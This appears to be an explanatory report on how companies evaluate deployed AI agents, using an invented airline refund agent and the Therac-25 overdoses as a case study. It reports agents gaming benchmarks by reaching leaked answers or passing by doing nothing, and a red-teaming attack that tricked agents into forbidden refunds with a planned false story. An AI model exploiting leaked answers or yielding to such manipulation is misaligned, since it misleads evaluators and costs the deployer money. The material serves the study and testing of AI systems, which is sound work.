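# Capability, behavioural and adversarial evaluations of AI systems that companies deploy, and the harm that follows when they are skipped

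## What is tested when a company deploys an AI system

In an evaluation of an AI system, a person or a program gives the system a task, records what it does and marks the result against a standard. Companies run evaluations to decide whether a system is good enough and safe enough to use with their customers, staff or data. The systems range from software that reads medical scans to agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over several steps, such as editing files or issuing refunds.

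A company can test an AI system in three ways before releasing it. A capability evaluation measures whether the system can do the job. A behavioural evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation in the research literature, examines what the system does when nobody steers it. In adversarial red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs that make the system do harm.

### From a model to a deployed system

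*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something that people can use. The customers of a bank or an airline never use the model by itself. The term "deployed system" covers the model, the company's written instructions, the documents and databases that the model can consult, the tools it can operate, the permissions on those tools, and the people who use it or check its work.

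*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, so that it can plan, act, observe and repeat. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, or adds aids such as memory.

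Several companies may build these parts. The developer is the company that trains the model, or that builds a product to sell to others. The deployer is the company, hospital or public body that puts the system into use. As Reid and colleagues describe, specialist suppliers now offer agents as a service, often with engineers who tailor the agent to the customer's environment, so a deployer doesn't need staff who could build one. An airline might rent an agent from a supplier that rents the model from a third company. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that many organisations can contribute components to one product, and proposes mapping which components each test covers and which organisation is responsible for each part.

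The model's developer has usually tested it, sometimes at great length, but has never seen the airline's refund rules and does not know what the refund tool will permit. The airline has this information but knows very little about how the developer trained the model.

A developer's test results may not fully carry over to the system a company deploys. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks (fixed public sets of test items), one on social bias and one on safety, to the same OpenAI model through the programming interface that testers mostly use and the ChatGPT website that the public uses. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points between the two. Switching on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, reversed which route did better. Repeating a question three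 times under identical conditions produced inconsistent answers for up to 21% of the questions.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both bare and wrapped in three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored trials. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average score. The third, which splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options. The effect of this scaffold also varied between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Scaffolding often makes little difference, but a deployer cannot tell from the developer's scores whether its own configuration is an exception, and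 Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Even if scores carried over perfectly, some faults would lie outside the model. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the harness, permissions and oversight through which it acts. If the airline sets no upper limit on its refund tool, no test of the model will reveal this. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adopts the safety-engineering view that safety is a property of the whole system, and that many accidents happen while every part works as intended. Engineers have long taught a similar lesson with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

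The system may also change after the test. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software once it is certified, but a vendor may update an AI model while a company is renting it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this difference as one reason older methods of safety assurance do not fit AI. Reid and colleagues therefore treat evaluation as a continuing task, in which the deployer has to establish that the system is fit for its purpose at release and for as long as it is in use.

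### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an airline puts an AI agent on its website to handle refunds. The agent can read the bookings database, look up fare rules and issue refunds through a tool. In this simplified example, the airline refunds refundable tickets in full, and refunds non-refundable tickets only if it cancelled the flight. The agent must pass any refund above $500 to a human employee. About 1,000 requests arrive each day.

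To evaluate this agent the airline needs a system under test, a set of situations, a grader and a threshold.

The company should test the agent as customers will use it, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions, but connected to a copy of the database so that no real money moves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, likewise says that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

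The situations might be 200 refund requests, each with a booking, a customer played by a person or another AI model, and a correct result. Some must be requests the agent should refuse, because otherwise an agent that refunds everyone would pass every test. Testers run each request several times because the result can vary between runs.

A grader decides whether a run counts as a success. It can be a person, a fixed rule in code, or another AI model. Code is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can mark down a good answer that takes an unexpected form. An AI grader handles free text better, but someone has to check its verdicts against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive. The grader also has to check the right evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader needs to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

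Graders can give credit to an airline agent that does nothing or breaks policy. A widely used test of customer-service agents, τ-bench, has an airline section much like the invented case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that each task supplies a database and a set of policy rules, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. When the agent should refuse a refund, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a reservations agent based on the successor test, τ²-bench. An AI grader records whether that agent complied with policy, but the result has zero weight in the final score, so an agent could skip a required check, issue the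 right refund and lose no points.

A test can also mark a good answer as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic counts this as a limit of the test, though an airline might well agree with the failing grade.

Finally, the company sets a threshold, the score at which it will release the system. If the airline accepts 95%, and the test requests resemble the real ones, it accepts about 50 mishandled requests a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what goes wrong in them, so a company may set separate thresholds for different faults or require a run to pass every grader. Gringras argues against basing the decision on any single overall safety score, because on the four benchmarks in that study, the reliability of such a score could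 be anywhere from useless to very good.

### Three questions about one refund agent

An agent can pass any two of the three kinds of evaluation and fail the third. For example, an early version of the airline's agent passes the behavioural and adversarial evaluations because it keeps to the rules, tells customers when it cannot find an answer, and resists attacks. But it fails the capability evaluation because it leaves airport taxes out of refunds on partly used return tickets.

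The airline switches to a better model, which fixes the arithmetic errors. The agent now pays the right sum on all 200 test requests, each of which explicitly asks for a refund, and attackers still fail. But many real customers with a cancelled flight just ask what happens next. The agent can pay them cash refunds, but unless asked, it tends to offer a voucher without mentioning that the airline owes them their money. A capability evaluation made up of explicit requests would miss this, and so would a search for ways to steal from the airline, because the customers are the ones who lose money.

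So the airline rewrites the instructions, and the agent begins to mention cash unprompted. It now passes tests of both ability and ordinary behaviour. Then a customer with a non-refundable ticket falsely claims that the airline cancelled the flight, and the agent pays without checking the flight record. Tests with honest customers would not have revealed this fault.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this last case. It used 20 of τ-bench's airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and ran each four times. A simulated customer who simply asked got the forbidden action from an agent built on GPT-4o in 42.5% of runs. An attacking program that first read the policy, then planned a false story and withheld any disqualifying facts, succeeded in 70%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither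 figure is a guide to current agents. The gap between them is more useful, because a company that tests only with customers who simply ask will think its agent safer than it is.

The division into three is a working convention, and researchers divide the field differently. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines capability evaluations much as above, as tests of how models perform on certain tasks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, call the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do the most fundamental one in the field. Their third category, however, is "control", which covers whether safety measures hold when the AI system itself works against them. They treat red-teaming as a technique for investigating any of the three properties. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) places red-teaming within capability evaluation.

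The American standards agency NIST (2025) uses another set of three: model testing with fixed prompts, red-teaming, and field testing with ordinary users. Its pilot study gives some reason for distinguishing between these kinds of test, because each application's risk score depended on which one was used. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 on its fixed prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in the field. A travel-planning application scored 0.72 on its fixed prompts and 2.88 under red-teaming. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other.

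The three questions also overlap. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires a model to have the right information and report it honestly, so a higher score may reflect more knowledge without more honesty. The questions are still a practical way for a deployer to divide the work, because the problems they reveal need different remedies. The airline's wrong sums called for a better model, and its failure to mention cash called for new instructions. The false cancellation story calls for a check against the flight record before the airline pays any money.

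### When a test counts as skipped

When a system has done harm, outsiders can rarely know whether anyone tested it first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, finds that even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test their systems. A company that publishes no test results may have many it keeps private, so evidence that it left out a test needs to be graded by its strength.

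The strongest grade is a documented omission, in which the company, a court or an official body has stated on the record that a particular test was not run. An example would be a regulator examining the airline's files and reporting that the airline had never tested the agent on customers who do not ask for cash.

An allegation in a lawsuit or complaint is weaker evidence. A passenger's lawyers who claim that the airline released the agent untested may be right, but they are arguing for a client and often write before they have seen any internal documents. If the parties settle, no court rules on the claim.

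The failure itself is the weakest evidence that a company skipped testing, because a tested system can fail in the same way. When customers post screenshots of the voucher offers, it is sometimes fair to conclude that an afternoon of testing would have caught the problem, especially if the fault appears at the first ordinary question. But the airline may have run the test and missed the fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that flaws often escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. The airline may also have found the fault and released the agent anyway, or the supplier may have changed the model a week after the agent passed its tests.

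The grade applies only to the claim that the test did not happen. Even a signed admission from the airline that it skipped the test would not establish whether the test would have prevented the harm.

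## The Therac-25 accidents and the tests that were not done

The Therac-25 accidents are among the most widely cited software accidents, and they show how hard it is to tell whether a missing test would have prevented harm. The manufacturer skipped a good deal of testing, but the researcher who has studied the case most closely thinks the usual tests would probably have missed the faults.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. It installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of those patients died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters, which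 were almost the only sources available. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the 1995 textbook *Safeware*, that no official body ever investigated the accidents. Much about how AECL wrote and tested the software therefore remains unknown.

### The turntable and the missing interlocks

A medical accelerator produces a beam of electrons, which can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine aims the beam at a target that converts it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then evens out the X-rays. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does.

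The Therac-25's equipment for electron and X-ray treatment sat on one turntable, which rotated the right set into the path of the beam. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the beam passed through a target and a filter. A third position held a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would land, and the machine was never supposed to fire in this position. If the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable in either of the other positions, the patient would receive many times the intended dose.

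The console would not show the overdose either. The beam was so intense that it saturated the instruments measuring the dose, which then gave a low reading.

Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against such a mismatch with interlocks, which are often mechanical or electrical devices that block a dangerous action whatever the software does. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. It was an older machine with a computer added for convenience, and its hardware could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all the older safety hardware. Software now moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right position.

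### Six overdoses in twenty months

The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half of the people who receive it, although a small area of the body can tolerate more. The doses below are reconstructions reported by Leveson and Turner, and clinics that later simulated one of the faults measured widely varying doses.

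| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Patient died of cancer in November; the overdose had ruined her hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably far lower than in 1987 | Patient needed skin grafts and survived |
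| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Patient died of complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Patient died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

The first patient told the technician at once that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers said it could not.

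After the Hamilton accident, AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the malfunction. The company suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part, and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could not be certain of the cause.

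The figure also made staff at Yakima less likely to suspect the machine when a patient developed striped burns a few months later. They considered an overdose, a reaction to chemotherapy and even the wires in her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had ruled out the machine because AECL had just made it so much safer. AECL also told them in writing that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had known about the Hamilton accident for seven months.

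### An edit within eight seconds

The operator at Tyler had used the machine for some time and typed quickly. On March 21, 1986 she entered "x", for X-rays, when she meant "e", for electrons. She often made this slip, because most of her patients needed X-rays. She corrected it in a few keystrokes. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what went wrong inside the machine from the account that AECL gave the FDA:

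1. The operator entered "x", filled in the remaining fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program that read the keyboard then set a flag to signal that data entry was complete.
2. A data-entry routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. During those 8 seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
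4. The software should have noticed the edit. While it set the magnets it waited several times, and it looked for edits during a wait only if a second flag was on. But the code turned that flag off at the end of the first wait, so it missed any edit made during the later ones.
5. Another program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine found its completion flag still set and moved on, with the beam settings for X-rays in place. Nothing in the software compared the settings with the turntable.

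Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the timing of several processes running at once. The screen displayed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped almost immediately and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the hospital's manuals did not explain, along with a dose far below the one she had ordered. The machine classified the problem as minor, so she could resume with a single key. She pressed it, as she usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when he received a second dose. The operator could not see or hear him because the intercom was broken and nobody had plugged in the video monitor.

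Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the Malfunction 54 error. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital checked for an electrical fault, found none, and returned the machine to service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, and the machine again displayed Malfunction 54 and delivered an overdose.

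This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. After much effort, they found that the malfunction depended on the speed of the editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, and succeeded only after Hager told him to work faster. So the company's engineers had followed much the same procedure as the operator, but more slowly than any experienced operator would.

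### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check where the beam would fall on the patient. Pressing a "set" button or typing the command at the console should then have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine waited for this, it ran a setup routine several hundred times for each treatment. A variable recorded whether the software still had to check the turntable's position. Zero meant the check could be skipped, and any other value meant it was required. The routine added 1 to the variable on every pass, although the programmer could have given it a fixed value of 1.

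The variable was stored in a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. On the 256th pass it returned to zero, and the software skipped the check for that pass. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment. The machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the mirror position, with no target in place and no magnets spreading the beam. AECL fixed the fault with a small change to the code, which set the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

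These two faults account for three of the six accidents. Nobody knows which software errors, if any, caused the overdoses at Marietta and Hamilton and the first one at Yakima. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, in which case the redesigned switches had never addressed the problem. Leveson and Turner object to the common claim that "a bug" caused the accidents, both because it is inaccurate and because it suggests that removing the bug would have made the machine safe. By February 1987 the FDA knew of at least two more software features that could expose a patient to radiation by mistake. One was that pressing certain ordinary editing keys at the wrong moment would start the beam.

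### What AECL had and had not tested

In March 1983, AECL carried out a formal safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. AECL assumed that extensive testing had already reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The only computer failures it included were apparently those caused by broken components or random electrical disturbances. On this basis, AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion. It justified neither number, and in Tyler software errors caused a very similar failure twice in three weeks.

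The analysis relied on limited testing. One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's quality assurance manager testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and had otherwise tested the machine as a whole. Leveson and Turner conclude that there was little testing of each piece of the program separately (unit testing). The same manager told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

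AECL also seems to have done little regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after each change to check that nothing else has broken. Leveson counts its absence among the signs that testing "was not done well". In December 1986 the FDA complained that AECL did not plan to repeat its test procedure after future modifications. Months later, a reviewer noticed that the company's test data for the Tyler repair appeared to prove the repair did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

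Some of these gaps are documented. AECL's own report excluded programming errors from the safety analysis, and AECL told the FDA in writing that no single test plan or test report existed for the software. The shortage of unit testing is a strong inference from sworn testimony, but nobody outside the company has seen what testing the programmer did on his own, and the lawyers who tried to question him settled their case before they could.

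No regulator had made up for the missing tests before the Therac-25 went on sale. The FDA required AECL only to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

AECL had reused software from its older machines. Parts of the Therac-25's program came from the Therac-6, whose software dated from 1972, and engineers had borrowed routines for electron treatment from the Therac-20. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

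Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler fault and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. At first he could not reproduce it. Then he noticed that whenever a new class of students began training on the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. After that the trouble would disappear for months. Borger realised that new students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in ways that no experienced operator would. He tried various editing sequences, found some that blew the fuses, and traced them to the bug that had caused the overdoses in Tyler. Leveson and Turner report that this took him two months, even though he knew what he was looking for.

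The fault injured nobody in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The centre had been replacing fuses since it bought the machine and had considered the problem a nuisance.

The faulty routines had run for years in the older machine without an injury, but this was very weak evidence of how safe they would be in the Therac-25. The older machine's interlocks had stopped the faulty beam so dependably that nobody had reason to look for a fault in the code. Leveson and Turner therefore warn against assuming that reused or off-the-shelf software is safer because it has been used a lot.

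Leveson calls the Therac-25's software highly reliable, since it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident there. AECL took this reliability, which is how often a system does its job, as proof of safety, which depends on what happens when it doesn't. A run of successes can prove little about a rare failure, partly because of arithmetic, but the kind of failure also matters. The same reliability would have been adequate if the errors had only blown a fuse.

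### Would the three evaluations have found the faults?

AECL would have concluded from a capability evaluation that the Therac-25 worked, because the machine could deliver the prescribed dose and almost always did. In effect, it had already passed a long test of this kind over thousands of hours of use.

In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators would have watched practised operators use the machine on ordinary working days. They would probably soon have seen operators dismiss warnings with a single key, without knowing what the warnings meant. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times because of the dose rate. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's messages. Her instructors had told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

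Such a test might also have caught the Tyler fault, because operators often made the mistake and would naturally correct it quickly. AECL had even encouraged speed by letting them copy values with the return key, a change it made before installing the first machine, in response to complaints about slow data entry. But a fast operator had treated patients at the Tyler clinic for two years before its first known overdose, so an observer who stayed for a month could easily have missed the fault.

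The students in Chicago came closest to adversarial red-teaming. They meant no harm, but they repeatedly triggered the fault by giving the machine inputs that its designers had not imagined. A company could have hired people to do the same on purpose, but those testers would have needed a way to tell when they had triggered the fault. On the Therac-25, no fuse would have blown to reveal it. The testers would have seen an unexplained code and a reading that suggested too little radiation, and they would have had to measure the beam independently to discover the overdose. Even Hager, who expected an overdose, first measured only about 804 rads, because his instrument had saturated.

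The counter fault would have been even harder to find by testing. A tester would have seen the position check work correctly unless they gave the command just as the counter rolled over to zero.

Leveson writes that the Therac-25's design was so complex that standard testing and verification would most likely have missed the known errors, and that there may have been others nobody has found. Miller, the FDA official, thought testing was unlikely ever to reveal all the errors that depend on an operator acting at a precise moment. Leveson argues that engineers should design software simple enough to test, which AECL had not done. The accidents therefore don't prove that more testing would have saved these patients, though it might have saved some of them.

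The case against the 1983 analysis is stronger. Even without finding either fault, an engineer could have asked what would happen if the software put the turntable in the wrong place. If AECL had included that possibility in the fault tree, leaving out the old interlocks would have been hard to defend.

### Protection that does not depend on finding the fault

In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a device to sense the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not install one, and four of the six overdoses happened after the consultant's report. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could no longer resume treatment by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced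 the number of times they could resume this way from five to three.

After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell its customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment until it had made approved changes. The final plan, of July 1987, included a sensor that displayed the turntable's position, a device that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the mirror position, and a circuit that cut the beam after one dangerously strong pulse. The circuit would work whether the pulse was caused by a race condition, a counter, a broken switch or a fault not yet identified.

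An AECL manager's statement, recorded in an FDA report, strongly supports this approach. The manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which the company had not yet installed, would have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima. If so, protection designed in response to one fault would have stopped another that its designers had not discovered. Miller, quoted by Leveson and Turner, could not say that AECL had found every software problem in the repaired machine, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

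Interlocks have limits too. They can only block hazards that an engineer has recognised, and they need a physical quantity to measure, such as the position of a turntable or the strength of a pulse. The people who pay for interlocks may also object to them. The Vancouver clinic added an interlock to its machine that AECL called redundant, though the other users disagreed.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looks back after thirty years and finds that companies still replace hardware protection with software and still trust calculated probabilities over experience. She writes that in every accident involving software that she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability estimate to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. She contrasts this with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and so excludes such estimates.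 Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years; in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. The programme surely changed more than the use of probabilities, so this record doesn't prove that excluding them made the difference, but it does show that people can make safety decisions without them.

### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

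A company that deploys an AI model is often in the position AECL was in when it reused routines from its earlier machines. The model has performed well for millions of people in a chat window, where a person reads each answer before acting on it. The company then connects the same model to a refund tool and removes the person, so a mistake that used to produce a bad paragraph can now cause a wrong refund. The model's earlier record is of limited use, as the Therac-20's was, because it depended on a safeguard that has since been removed.

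An employee who approves an AI agent's actions all day, nearly all of them correct, may come to press the approval button out of habit, as the Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed. A deployer that sees only its own customers' complaints cannot easily recognise a pattern, and neither could the hospitals when AECL told each of them that there had been no other cases.

The faults are less alike. AECL's engineers could trace each known error to particular lines of code and correct it. An AI model has no line of code that contains the decision to offer a voucher instead of cash, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. A developer who retrains the model to remove one fault cannot be sure what else has changed, so regression testing is more important than it was for AECL.

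In another respect, the comparison is too generous to AI companies. The Therac-25's known faults appeared only when the operator acted within a few seconds or at one exact moment. A refund agent that never mentions cash shows its fault to any customer who asks an ordinary question, so Leveson's doubt about standard testing applies much less there. She and Turner also considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors at all. Leveson argues that most software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the software does what its makers specified but they specified the wrong thing or forgot something. The agent that offered vouchers without mentioning cash is closer to that pattern, since nobody had told it to inform customers of their rights.

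A circuit that cuts the Therac-25's beam only has to stop accidental faults, which do not adapt to it, whereas a fraudster who meets a $500 limit on refunds may ask for $499 ten times. An interlock also cannot stop harms that it has no way to measure. The airline can cap what its agent pays out, but it has no instrument that detects a misleading answer. The nearest equivalent is a filter that checks the agent's replies before customers see them, and that filter is also software that someone has to test.

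## Capability evaluations: can the system do the job

A capability evaluation needs test cases chosen beforehand and a count of the failures, so the hours of use that AECL counted as testing did not qualify. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the system under test, the cases, the grader and a baseline for comparison as parts of an evaluation. The framework prescribes no order, but an airline testing its refund agent would settle these points roughly in the order below, because an early mistake carries through to the score.

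### Defining the task

The airline wants to know whether the agent can handle refunds, but it can only observe what the agent does with particular requests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test that checks only the amount of each refund has low construct validity, because an agent could pass it and still send the money to an expired card or fail to tell the customer when the money will arrive.

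A test that counts only false statements can give a perfect score to a chatbot whose answers are incomplete. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI, which Americans were consulting before the November 2026 midterm elections. CyberScoop reported that the error rates of both had dropped to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But when the researchers asked about current primary races for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time. Answers linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time, though the researchers considered such a link the most important measure of usefulness to a voter.

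An evaluation's result also depends on what the testers count as an error. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Each group chose its own chatbots, questions and grading standard, so both figures may be right.

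Carro and colleagues warn evaluators not to confuse a criterion, such as "the customer was treated correctly", with the metric used to measure it. The airline should therefore write down its criterion first. It might count a run as a success only if an eligible customer gets the correct amount through the original payment method, an ineligible customer gets a refusal with the correct reason, any refund request above $500 is referred to an employee, and the customer knows what happens next.

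### Choosing the cases

Real requests from the airline's records make better tests than requests its employees invent, which tend to be clearer and more complete than real ones. Suppose the airline draws 200 at random from last year's requests. If 3% of that year's requests involved partly used return tickets, the sample will contain about six of them, too few to show whether the agent now gets the airport taxes right. The airline can add 40 more of these requests, as long as it reports their results separately or weights them back down to 3% in the overall score.

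Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) sampled real work on a much larger scale for *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project to a standard that a client would accept. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and removed those that a standard test could not handle, such as those requiring physical labour. They then recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of checks. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

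Filters like these make a test practical, but they can also make it easier than the job. If the airline drops every request that took three phone calls to resolve, on the grounds that nobody can agree on the right answer, its score will measure only how well the system handles simple requests.

Someone also has to check the answer key, since the refund that an employee paid last year may have been wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose for all the agents when only the other 26 tasks were used.

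A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes a published test, the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to prevent this.

Answers can also leak during the test. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks that the researchers found when they audited their software for running agents on GAIA, a public set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. A file the agent could access contained the correct answer, file paths included the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers have since closed all three leaks.

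The airline's test requests have never been online, but its copy of the bookings database may still show the refunds that employees eventually paid, and the agent could look them up. The engineers could also spoil the test by rewriting the agent's instructions until it passes on all 200 requests. To find out whether the agent has improved, the airline needs a separate set of requests that the engineers have not seen.

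### Testing the system that customers will use

In IFPG's October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as how and when to register, were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When a tester asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have registered too late.

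Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its research through the API, the interface that programmers use, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable. NPR describes that check as an internal study, so the dispute is hard for outsiders to settle.

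Other research shows that testing a model through its API rather than its chatbot can change its score, but gives no simple rule for correcting the score. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings did not reliably close it. If Claude's voting answers followed this average, the API test would have made Claude look slightly better than it was, whereas Anthropic's objection implies that the test made Claude look worse.

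Safeguards, however, can behave very differently from accuracy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot responses in long conversations, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller, and the chat version behaved slightly worse. Anthropic's objection is therefore plausible, but checking it requires asking the same questions through both the chat interface and the API.

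When a county builds its own voter helpline on a model's API, a test of the API reflects the helpline more accurately than a test of the public website, because the helpline gets whatever the API provides. Meta therefore went too far in 2024 when it called an earlier set of election findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024).

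The airline should likewise record its full configuration, including the settings and spending limit, with every result. Otherwise, it will not know why the score changed.

### Giving the model a fair chance

A test can also understate what a model can do. In the Princeton researchers' original setup for GAIA, a missing piece of software made the agent fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Anyone reading the scores might have concluded that the models could not work with spreadsheets.

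Elicitation means setting up a model so that it shows its full ability. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, reran Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark called CORE-Bench using a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model did far better than it had in the original scaffold, especially after *HAL* corrected some grading errors by hand. *HAL* now considers the benchmark solved.

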